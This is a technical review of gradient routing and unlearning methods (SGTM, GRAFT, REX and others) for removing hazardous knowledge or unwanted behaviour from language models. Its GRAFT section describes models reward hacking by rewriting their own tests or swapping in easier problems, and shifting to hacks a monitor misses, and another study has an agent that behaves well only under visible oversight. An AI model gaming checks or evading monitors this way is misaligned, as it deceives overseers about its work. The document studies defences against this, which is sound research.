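The earlier layers now get −0.2 × 1.4 = −0.28, where they used to get −1. They learn less overall, but 0.9 of the 1.4 now comes through the module, so the retained parameters in those layers are largely learning to give the module better input. For example, if the module needs input that identifies the names of viral proteins, an earlier layer may learn to detect those names, and the detector stays in the network after the module is removed.

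In a LessWrong post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) argued that a model has no pressure to duplicate dangerous facts elsewhere if it can always get them from the module. A commenter writing as "the gears to ascension" replied that gradients flowing back through the module would train earlier layers on the same material. The commenter estimated about a 63% chance that the whole network would still learn significantly more of the unwanted behaviour than a model trained on filtered data, and suggested stopping gradients from flowing back past the module.

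SGTM already closes this path on labelled text by discarding the retained parameters' gradients. A stop-gradient would also close it on unlabelled text, where it is still open, but module neurons in early layers could then no longer learn to prepare input for module neurons in later ones. A module that can't build up its knowledge over several layers would probably absorb less. The commenter thought experiments of a practical size could settle the question.

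### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues give a three-step argument for why a module might absorb unlabelled knowledge. First, training on labelled text builds features in the module that are useful for a broader subject. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the error on that text. Because little error remains, the rest of the network does not learn the same features again. They add that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it. Nardo describes the module as "a path of least resistance", but cautions that if it is too small for the knowledge, the model will have to store some of it elsewhere.

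DEMix breaks the argument at the middle step, because its virology expert is switched off whenever the general expert handles an unlabelled virology paper.

Cloud and colleagues tested the two designs on their children's stories by hiding the labels of a random share of the forest stories and treating those stories as general text. Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did whenever any labels were missing. By Nardo's reading of the chart, the increase was about 0.5 with half the labels, against 0.3 for filtering, and 0.25 with a quarter of the labels, against 0.15. With DEMix, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories whenever any labels were missing. The general expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on far more text overall, so it was better than the forest expert even on forest stories.

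Routing made the model somewhat worse at general stories, roughly in proportion to how much text was routed. It is therefore unclear how much of the higher loss on forest text came from general damage to the model. A control model trained through the same steps without routing performed almost as well after its extra neurons were deleted, so the deletion alone wasn't responsible for the damage.

Labels can also be incomplete because they cover only the most obvious words. When Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, other tokens also aligned with that dimension. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" ranked just below "California". "Sacramento", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds" ranked lower, along with a few apparently unrelated tokens such as "villain".

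The virology model, in which only 20 tokens were routed, showed a similar effect. After ablation, repair and a little retraining on virology, its loss on virology text was 0.182 higher than at the start, or 0.171 higher with those 20 tokens excluded. On general web text, the increase was 0.032. Deleting neurons may raise loss more on technical prose than on ordinary web pages, so absorption may not explain the whole difference, but the effect clearly wasn't limited to the routed tokens.

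### Where the updates go

Higher loss after ablation is indirect evidence of absorption, so Shilov and colleagues also looked for it in the gradients. They took an SGTM model trained on perfectly labeled English and Spanish stories and gave it test stories in both languages, treating them as unlabeled and turning off all masking. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient for the module's parameters by the size of those parameters, and did the same for the retained parameters. This relative gradient norm indicates how strongly a story would change each part of the network relative to the size of that part's parameters.

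Spanish stories mostly updated the module, and English stories mostly updated the retained parameters. The module's updates were also much stronger for Spanish than for English. Absorption would produce this pattern, and Shilov and colleagues take it as confirmation that absorption occurs in practice.

The retained parameters fit the prediction less well. English updated them only slightly more than Spanish did. Yet the model's forgetting of Spanish had barely weakened with up to 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, whereas the retained parameters should have learned a good deal from that text if gradient size measured learning. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. A batch of Spanish might change the retained parameters a lot without making them much better at Spanish.

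The comparison has two other limits. The model's module had already specialised on all the Spanish text, so the comparison can't show where updates went early in training, when the module had learned little. It also compares Spanish with English, but the question is whether the module reduces what the retained parameters learn from Spanish. A more direct test would run the model on the same unlabelled Spanish story with the module on and then off, and compare the updates to the retained parameters.

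### Measuring leakage in tokens

For an auditor, the amount of knowledge that got through matters more than the route it took. Shilov and colleagues measure it by asking how much target text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. They then found the point on this curve that matched the ablated SGTM model, and defined

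leakage = Spanish tokens at the matching point ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

In their example, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled. The ablated model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns from the text the filter missed just as an ordinary model would.

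For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every level of labelling. The module had 64 neurons per layer and one attention head in every model, so its share of the MLP neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to 1/32 in the largest. The larger models leaked less even though their modules were relatively smaller, but they also trained on more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. The range from 8 to 64 million parameters is also a narrow basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger. A module of fixed size would also eventually fill up, as Nardo's caveat implies.

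The ratio is biased in both directions. Deleting a module can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish tokens, which raises the loss even if some knowledge of Spanish remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training one adjustment per vocabulary item after ablation. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison across sizes simple, so the true leakage could be higher than 0.007. However, the embeddings had been trained on the 574 million labelled Spanish tokens, and any Spanish the model kept from those tokens counts in the numerator but not in the denominator, which would make the leakage from unlabelled text look too large.

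Even when the leakage ratio is low, the retained parameters can also learn a lot in absolute terms. At a leakage of 0.02, they would learn as much from 287 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model learns from 5.7 million. That hardly matters for children's Spanish, but a few papers can be enough to describe a dangerous technique in full, and in that case the absolute amount matters more than the ratio.

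### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM under similar conditions by labelling only half of the training data. They report the result as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss. On a removed domain, a lower ratio is better, though even a perfectly filtered model would score above zero.

With the relevant modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains. Data filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. Their scores were bound to be close because both methods treat unlabelled virology as general text and train the main network on it. GRAM's core trained on the same unlabelled text, but with every module running, and it learned much less that it could use without them.

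Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly. Disruption could also explain part of the difference. The core always ran with all four modules on for unlabelled text, so it may have come to depend on them for domain text. If so, the core would know more about the removed domains than its higher loss suggests. GRAM's performance on general text stayed competitive, which rules out broad damage but not damage confined to those domains. The rule for unlabelled batches also means that every module trained on half of the general text, so the modules may also hold knowledge from outside their domains.

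### When labels miss the same things every time

In the experiments described so far, labels were missing at random. Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers of varying quality on the Spanish stories. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did whenever the classifier missed any Spanish text, most clearly when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it. Those errors were random too, so the Spanish text without labels was just like the text with them. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers in another language or the virology in a manual for pig farmers. The module then gets no labelled examples of that kind, and can absorb it only if what it learned from other text carries over.

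The Wikipedia experiment comes closer to this. A classifier gave each article a single topic label, so biology in an article about medicine or chemistry was never labelled as biology. SGTM's ablated model still had a higher biology loss than the weakly filtered model, which had trained on the same medicine and chemistry articles. However, the test used articles that the same classifier had labelled as biology. Any biology that occurs only in articles about medicine would therefore have been neither labelled nor tested.

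Two studies of reinforcement learning address systematic gaps more directly. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The modules in these studies hold unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge, but the problem of missing labels is much the same.

#### An agent that can see when it has oversight

Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to go to a diamond on a five-by-five grid that also held a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 moves. For each of those two squares, a random draw decided whether it was under oversight. If the agent reached a square without oversight, the training program registered that it had reached the diamond or the ghost, but not which one. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

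The agent's network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. All other episodes trained the whole network. After training, Cloud and colleagues steered the agent by using only the diamond expert.

An agent trained for comparison received ordinary rewards of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other diamond or ghost. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts otherwise. Training only on episodes with a known outcome didn't work, however long it ran. The diamond expert scored reasonably well when 1% of squares had oversight, and at 5% it matched the score the other methods reached with six times as much oversight.

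The agent could see the gaps in oversight, which makes learning hard for any method based on rewards. The setup was easier for absorption because each expert trained on a representative sample of the behaviour it was meant to absorb. Oversight applied at random to both diamonds and ghosts, all over the grid.

#### GRAFT: a monitor with a blind spot

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by rewriting the tests for its own code. They labeled hacks with a monitor that flagged some kinds and always missed others.

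GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) adds two equal sets of neurons to every MLP layer of a frozen pretrained model. One set is the module, and the other is the retained adapter, which stays after training. Both run while the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags the attempt as a hack, only the module learns from it. Otherwise both sets learn. The module's gradient is doubled on flagged attempts because flagged hacks would otherwise get less total reinforcement than unflagged ones, which would act as a hidden penalty. In separate anchor steps, the retained adapter runs and learns alone, ideally on tasks where hacking is impossible.

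The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model had to combine a few numbers into an expression equal to a target, and return both its solution and a test to check it. It earned the reward if its solution passed its own test. The monitor caught every case where the model substituted a test that always passes, but missed the cases where the model deleted the rule about using each number once or swapped in an easier problem.

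When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped substituting the test and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the full model substituted the test in up to 38% of attempts. After ablation, hacks of any kind occurred in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On problems where hacking was impossible, the ablated model solved roughly 16 percentage points more than the starting model. With the same two sets of neurons but no routing, the hacking rate was still about 22%, so routing accounted for most of the reduction.

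The hacks that the monitor missed never became common during training, because substituting the test already earned the reward. The module therefore had little unflagged hacking to absorb, so this result probably isn't absorption across a blind spot, though it looks like it.

Six toy environments with SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, provide a better test. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and gets extra reward for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor misses answers in which "indeed" is the only such word. Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. In some of the environments, the full model kept producing both flagged and unflagged hacks throughout training with GRAFT, so the retained adapter was exposed to many of the unflagged ones. Ablation still removed more hacking than any other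 method compared, though often with a worse score on the intended task.

The monitor influenced the reward in these runs. For the anchor steps, Ward and colleagues used the same environment and penalised flagged answers when the retained adapter ran alone. They had also tuned the environments so that ordinary training led mostly to hacks the monitor could detect, although they did not choose the split to favour GRAFT.

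That choice mattered in at least one environment. When they swapped the hacks that the monitor caught with those it missed, GRAFT still worked in two environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacking. In a third environment, addition, the ablated model hacked about 60% of the time. The share of hacks visible at the start of training can't fully explain this result, because the swapped monitor would have caught only about a fifth of them in both the addition environment and the banana environment, where GRAFT succeeded. Presumably it also matters how the mix of hacks changes during training and how similarly the model represents the two kinds.

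#### Hidden hacks in fixed training data

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. They labelled a random fifth of the hacking sessions and left the rest mixed in with the honest ones, so 44% of the unlabelled data was hacking. They then tested each model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat.

After ablation, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked on about 30% of the tasks, and a version of GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on less than 5% of the tasks, and the differences were less clear. Each method had only one training run.

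Since the data were fixed, the module can't have worked by making the unlabelled hacks rarer. A random sample of hacks, however, doesn't systematically miss any type of hack. Curiously, the GRAFT model hacked less than the perfectly filtered one. If GRAFT had only kept the retained adapter from learning to hack, the two models should have hacked about equally often. Something in the training seems to have pushed the retained adapter away from hacking, even under instructions to hack.

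#### Three possible mechanisms

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for GRAFT's results. The first is preempted exploration, in which the model seldom produces unflagged hacks because flagged ones already earn the reward. The second is inoculation, in which each unflagged hack causes a smaller update because the module has already made such hacks likely. The third is absorption, which they define more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues do, as the module taking a larger share of each update. In the four-neuron layer, the drop in the output gradient from −1 to −0.2 corresponds to inoculation, and the module's larger change in input weight corresponds to absorption in this narrower sense.

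They consider their evidence for the last two mechanisms limited. GRAFT did better than a method that trains the module first and then freezes it, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed module isn't enough. But in exploratory toy experiments that they did not publish in detail, gradient norms did not separate strongly between the module and the retained adapter, as they had for Shilov and colleagues. The settings also differ. SGTM trained a whole network from scratch with a small module, while GRAFT added two equal-sized sets of adapter weights to an already trained network.

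The form of the module also affects whether it can specialise. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated hacking less well than added neurons, and they suggest this is because adapters on the same weight matrix tend to get similar updates. Two adapters on a matrix W give W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, the loss would depend only on their sum, so the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would always be equal. An unlabelled example would then change both by the same amount, whatever either had learned before. Low-rank adapters only approximate this case, but the same tendency may keep them alike. Added neurons have their own input and output weights, so a neuron that already responds to hacking can get a larger update from the next hack.

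#### From hacking to virology

GRAFT's module sometimes learned more than the kind of hack it was trained on. In a version of LeetCode, a set of programming exercises, the full model wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which had been impossible in training. It hacked in 39.6% of attempts, against 11.5% for the base model, and ablating the module reduced the rate to 9.9%. But Ward and colleagues also tested five prompts that differed more from the training format. On four of them, the full model hacked about as often as the base model, so what the module had learned did not carry over.

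These results may not apply to knowledge, for two reasons. First, the pretrained model underneath GRAFT was frozen and could already hack, so ablation could remove a tendency that training had added, but not the ability itself. Second, preempted exploration has no counterpart in pretraining, where the text is fixed and a model can't skip a paper on viruses in favor of an easier one.

Ward and colleagues identify a condition under which GRAFT can fail, which is when what the module learns from flagged examples doesn't generalise to the ones the monitor missed. A virology module could fail in the same way if the labels missed papers that have little in common with the labelled ones. A developer could test for this before relying on absorption by leaving one subtopic, such as coronaviruses, out of the labels and then measuring how much the ablated model knows about it.

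## Moving knowledge into a module after pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can direct knowledge of virology into a module as the model learns it. But many developers who might want such a module already have a trained model, with knowledge of virology spread throughout the network. Gradient masking controls where a model stores what it learns next, but doesn't affect the knowledge already in its retained parameters.

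Absorption also makes it harder to move knowledge into a module after pretraining. The retained parameters already predict virology text, so a new module has little left to learn from it. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) points out that training now most easily uses the neurons that already hold the information.

Moving knowledge into a module therefore means copying it there and erasing the original from the retained parameters. Copying is easy, but erasing is harder because unlearning often only suppresses knowledge.

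### Erasing first

Schoepf and colleagues started with the problem of erasing what small image classifiers had learned from bad training data. The data included 1,000 corrupted images, most of them mislabeled, and the researchers assumed that the developer had found between 10% and 100% of these. If some remain undiscovered, retraining without the known ones isn't enough, because the model learns the same errors from the rest.

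REM first creates the module by adding randomly initialised channels to each layer. It then applies negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the wrong labels, to the original parameters until the classifier stops giving those labels to the known bad images. This damages the classifier, so Schoepf and colleagues repair it by training on all the data, including the bad images that haven't been identified. During the repair, the known bad images all run through the same random subset of the new channels, while every other image has its own subset. Throughout, they keep applying the unlearning loss to the original parameters. Finally, they delete the new channels.

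In one test, adding a small pattern to an image made the classifier assign it to a fixed class. The developer knew of half the images with the pattern. The original parameters alone assigned images with the pattern to that class 99% of the time at the start and about 10% at the end, which is chance for ten classes. With the module attached, the network still assigned them to that class.

Schoepf and colleagues also multiplied accuracy on clean images by accuracy on corrupted ones (judged by their true labels) and averaged the result over three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. REM scored 73.4 out of 100, NPO alone scored 56.4, and retraining without the known corrupted images scored 48.5. A version that replaced redirection with ordinary repair still scored 69.8, so the module added less than four points. NPO had to erase the original copy, because deleting the module removes only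 what the repair would otherwise have put back.

### Copying first

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX (relocating into removable experts), a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory that starts by copying knowledge into a module. REX works on mixture-of-experts language models. In each layer of these models, a router scores every expert for the current token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring experts using gate weights that sum to 1. Jin and colleagues used the open models Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma has 128 in each of 30. All three run eight experts per token, alongside an MLP that is always on. REX adds eight experts to every layer, and these added experts form the module.

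Jin and colleagues targeted knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. They measured both with WMDP, a set of 4,157 four-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) compiled in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25%.

REX chooses which experts to copy by counting how often the router picks each one on target text and on general text, then taking the eight in each layer with the largest difference. An expert that runs on 12% of target tokens and 2% of general ones is a better source than one that runs on 30% and 29%, whose copy would carry little that is specific to the target. REX copies each expert together with its row in the router, adding a little noise, so the copy starts with almost the same scores. It scales the source expert down to between 0.3 and 0.7 of its strength, because at full strength the sources would compete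 with their copies for target tokens, and setting them to zero would badly damage general capability.

The next stage, called relocation, is further training in which only the experts and routers can change. Training updates only the module's experts on target text and only the original experts on general text. It updates the routers on both. On general text, the program also sets the scores of the module's experts to minus infinity before the router picks eight experts, so only original experts can run. SGTM switches its module off on labelled general text for the same reason. Jin and colleagues expect the target knowledge in the original experts to fade because nothing in this training reinforces it.

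According to the paper's appendix, the learning rate for the module's experts was zero in four of the six combinations of model and domain, including biosecurity on Qwen3.5. In those runs, target text trained only the routers, so the module learned no target knowledge at this stage. It held only what its source experts had held, including any general knowledge, and the rest of the "relocation" consisted of rerouting and forgetting.

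### Training the router

The mask on general text applies only during relocation. Afterwards the router scores every expert on every token, so it must itself send target text to the module and keep general text away. Jin and colleagues train it with two extra losses. The first uses the routing mass z, the share of the gate weight that goes to the module's experts, averaged over a batch and over all layers:

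target text: mass loss = weight × max(0, 0.75 − z)

general text: mass loss = weight × max(0, z − 0.02)

This penalises the router when the module gets less than 75% of the weight on target text (65% for Gemma) or more than 2% on general text. But a module expert could still be among the eight that run on a general token, with a tiny gate weight. The rank loss deals with that case. Let h be the highest score of any module expert on a general token, and s₈ the eighth-highest score among the original experts:

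rank loss = max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

The loss is zero only if every module expert scores at least 0.1 below the level it would need in order to run.

Relocation raised the module's routing mass on biosecurity text from 17–27% across the three models to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. That increase came from much less training, because the cybersecurity corpus is smaller and relocation used only about 7 million target tokens, compared with roughly 160 million for biosecurity. On general text, the highest routing mass was 20.2%, for Intern-S2 with the biosecurity module, which is ten times the ceiling in the mass loss.

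Routing mass shows which experts process a token, but an expert that no longer runs on virology may still hold knowledge of it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that ordinary unlearning methods often teach the router in a mixture-of-experts model to send hazardous questions elsewhere, leaving the experts that hold the answers intact. When they forced those experts to run, they recovered 11% of the knowledge, compared with 3% when they had constrained the router during unlearning. REX deliberately moves target text away from the original experts. Deleting the module sends that text back to them, but not necessarily to the ones that used to handle it. Jin and colleagues report no test that forces the original experts to run.

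### What stays after excision

The model retained much of the knowledge after the module was removed. The table shows accuracy on WMDP in per cent. The last two columns involve a further step, an unlearning method that Jin and colleagues call residual cleanup.

| | Original model | After relocation, module on | Module removed | Module removed, then cleanup | Cleanup only, on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
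| Biosecurity, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Biosecurity, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 30.9 |

Removing the module from Gemma lowered its score by only 6.0 points in biosecurity and 1.5 in cybersecurity. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect on its biosecurity score, so the 15-point drop from removing its module depended on which experts were removed. According to Jin and colleagues, some of the remaining knowledge is in the original experts, which did not fully forget it, and some is in the attention layers and always-on MLPs, which relocation did not train.

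A filtered model would probably also score above the 25% expected by chance, so it would be wrong to count everything above 25% as leftover hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues started from finished models and had no filtered model to compare with.

They did test which parts of relocation mattered, using Intern-S2 and biosecurity. Every version below copied the same experts and used the same data.

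| Gradient masking | Mask before expert selection | Routing losses | WMDP with module removed | Points lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.4 | 15.8 |

With gradient masking alone, the rule REX shares with SGTM, the model scored 68.4% on biosecurity questions after the module was removed. The full method scored about four points lower, but it didn't put more knowledge into the module, since removing the module lowered the score slightly more under gradient masking alone. The full method's score was already lower before removal, at 79.4% compared with 84.2%. The additional mechanisms seem to have made the whole model forget some biosecurity knowledge rather than move it into the module. The mask before expert selection helped a little alongside the routing losses and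 made the results slightly worse without them. These are single runs a few points apart, so the order of the middle rows may not mean much.

### How the cleanup works

The cleanup lowered biosecurity scores by a further 30.5 to 36.6 points. In all six settings, the cleanup accounted for more than half of the total fall from the original model's score, and for Gemma it accounted for more than four fifths. So whether REX removes knowledge or hides it depends largely on what the cleanup does.

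It uses representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble its own activations on target text. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) the same activations before the cleanup:

loss = average over target text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over general text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here u is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect general text. An early version of the method, CUT, instead used the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at [hazardous subject]" and "You are an expert at [hazardous subject]".

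*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that if every target token reaches the same point, the later layers get the same input whatever the question was, so they can only respond to every question the same way. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the model less confident in each next token, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical. The paper also finds that RMU works poorly at middle and later layers, where the activations on target text can be larger than c and the training fails to converge.

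The cleanup in REX changes only MLPs in three early layers (layers 5 to 7 for biosecurity on Gemma, and layers 7 to 9 in the other five settings). RMU may have overwritten some knowledge in those layers, but it can't have erased anything from the others. Most of the fall probably occurs because later layers still hold their knowledge but no longer receive input they can use. The cleanup also freezes the routers, which rules out the most direct form of the shortcut that Zhu and colleagues describe, although scrambled activations may still lead later routers to pick different experts.

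Li and colleagues, however, concluded from their experiments on the early version that the method does more than mask the knowledge. Probes trained on the unlearned model's activations answered WMDP questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original model, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps against the unlearned one. But the method is designed to disrupt activations, so a probe that reads them would fail whether or not the later parameters still held the answers. The jailbreak experiment also used only one question from each of two domains.

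There is also reason to expect later training to undo the effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this weakness to RMU's gradient, much of which lies along the directions in which the activations already vary most. Changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

### After ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested how well the removal lasts by fine-tuning their models on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science material filtered out. On Qwen3.5, REX's biosecurity score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. A separately tuned baseline that used RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 84.0% after the same fine-tuning. REX also had the lowest final score in the other five settings, although its score on Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. They conclude that, of the methods they tried, only REX preserves forgetting under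 further training.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX and the baselines differently, so the comparison wasn't like for like. For REX, they reattached the module to the cleaned model, fine-tuned the two together, and then removed the module again. They fine-tuned the baselines directly. REX's procedure suits a developer that fine-tunes the model itself before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the module and can only fine-tune the cleaned model.

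An ablation near the end of their paper covers that case. It starts from the same excised and cleaned model and fine-tunes it without the module. These are the biosecurity scores:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fine-tuned | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| Cleanup only, fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the module | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the module, then excised | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
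| REX before cleanup and fine-tuning, module removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |

Without the module, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 scored almost exactly as they had before the cleanup. Fine-tuning on text with no life science in it had restored their scores, which is strong evidence that the cleanup had mostly suppressed knowledge in these two models. Gemma regained about 60% of what it had lost. In cybersecurity, the three models ended between 35.7% and 35.9%, regaining between a third and a half of their losses.

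The effect of excision held up better. After fine-tuning without its module, the REX model still scored about 16 points lower in biosecurity than a model that had received only the cleanup, and 20 to 23 points lower than the original model. The gap from the original model is a third or a little more of that model's margin over chance, and it is a more realistic measure of what REX removed than the drop from 83.2% to 32.4%. On the same terms, REX beat every usable baseline in biosecurity by 5 to 13 points. In cybersecurity, it was ahead on two models and level with the best baselines on Gemma.

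Jin and colleagues attribute the much better results of fine-tuning with the module attached to the router, which sends target-related tokens to the module, so that removing the module also removes whatever the model learned from them. That can't fully explain the biosecurity result, because the fine-tuning data contained little relevant text. The module may also have removed the pressure to repair the damage. Reattaching it to the cleaned Qwen3.5 brought the score back to 80.8%, so unscrambling the early layers during fine-tuning could add little. Intern-S2 fits this explanation. It reached only 61.9% with its module reattached, fine-tuning then raised that to 78.6%, and its excised version regained the most of the three.

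The 42.8% figure therefore describes Qwen3.5 as released. Jin and colleagues don't report what happens when a user fine-tunes that version again, and they never fine-tuned an excised model on biosecurity text.

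## Comparing the ablated model with one that never saw the data

An auditor checking whether a model retains virology knowledge after ablation will usually test its outputs first, since that requires only virology text and a way to run the model. The simplest test measures how much the loss on that text rises after ablation. If it barely rises, the removal has failed. A large rise is harder to interpret, because loss can go up even when the knowledge remains in the model. Stricter tests correct the loss for known distortions, compare it with the loss of a model trained on filtered data, or use questions with right and wrong answers instead.

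### How ablation can inflate the loss

A few tokens to which a model gives almost no probability can greatly raise its average loss. The models that Shilov and colleagues trained choose among 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. An ablated model that gives a Spanish word a probability of one in a billion has a much higher loss on that word, 20.7. Such a model has learned not to predict Spanish words, but it may still give the ones that fit a higher probability than the ones that don't.

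SGTM's training probably encourages this, because the program switches the module off only for labelled English stories. The network is therefore never trained to predict Spanish words without its module.

To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues calibrate each model before measuring its loss. A language model first gives every token v a score z, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The calibration adds one trained number b to each logit:

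p(v) = exp(z_v + b_v) / Σ exp(z_u + b_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the 50,257 values of b learn, and they learn to minimise

target loss + 100 × general loss

In the example above, raising the word's logit by 12 would multiply its probability by about 160,000 and cut the loss from 20.7 to 8.7. Because b is the same in every context, it can correct the model's estimate of how common a word is, but not its predictions of where the word belongs. The factor of 100 keeps the adjustment from improving the target loss at the expense of general text. Shilov and colleagues calibrate the filtered models in the same way, using target text those models never trained on, so every model gets the same help.

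After calibration, an SGTM model with 1% of its Spanish text unlabelled had almost the same loss on Spanish as a perfectly filtered model. It was somewhat worse at English, performing about as well as a model filtered with the same 1% of errors did four fifths of the way through training.

Calibration only undoes suppression that is the same everywhere. Suppose an ablated model gives "capsid" a low probability in virology papers but a normal one elsewhere. A fixed adjustment would have to raise the word's probability in every kind of text, so it would recover little.

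### Which tokens the loss comes from

A high average loss can also come from a small share of the tokens. If a model predicted 98% of biology tokens as well as before and failed badly on the rest, its average loss would be high even though most of its biology knowledge was intact. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the loss on every token in their biology test articles. Compared with the filtered models, the ablated SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses and no long tail of extreme ones, so its higher average came from doing somewhat worse on many tokens.

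Roland and colleagues looked at single sentences instead. In one about how the herpes simplex virus stays dormant, switching off GRAM's virology module raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly changed it on grammatical words. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than results from a whole test set. An auditor could combine the two checks by comparing an ablated and a filtered model on every token of a large test set. If ablation removed the same knowledge that filtering kept out, both models should predict the same words poorly.

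### Biology on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment compares SGTM with the weak and strict filters described earlier. All the models had 254 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text. Shilov and colleagues tested the models on biology, on the three neighbouring subjects that only the strict filter dropped, and on general topics such as history and geography, and averaged the losses over three training runs.

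A model damaged by ablation has a higher loss on everything, including biology. To allow for this, they compared the models at points in training where their losses on general topics were equal. At every such point, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with articles on military history and warfare as the target.

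To convert the final losses into equivalent compute, they trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve for each group of topics:

loss = α × C^(−β)

C is the training compute, and α and β are fitted constants. The table gives the results as a share of the compute used to train the unfiltered 254-million-parameter model.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
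|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed biology best, but its margin is less certain than the other figures. Compute grows with the square of model size in these runs, so the smallest ordinary model used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute. SGTM's 1% is therefore below the range that Shilov and colleagues measured.

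They put SGTM's compute penalty on general topics at 5% in one place and 6% in another, relative to an unfiltered model. A developer choosing between SGTM and filtering would give up more, because the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general topics. The difference between SGTM and the weak filter is about 15 percentage points.

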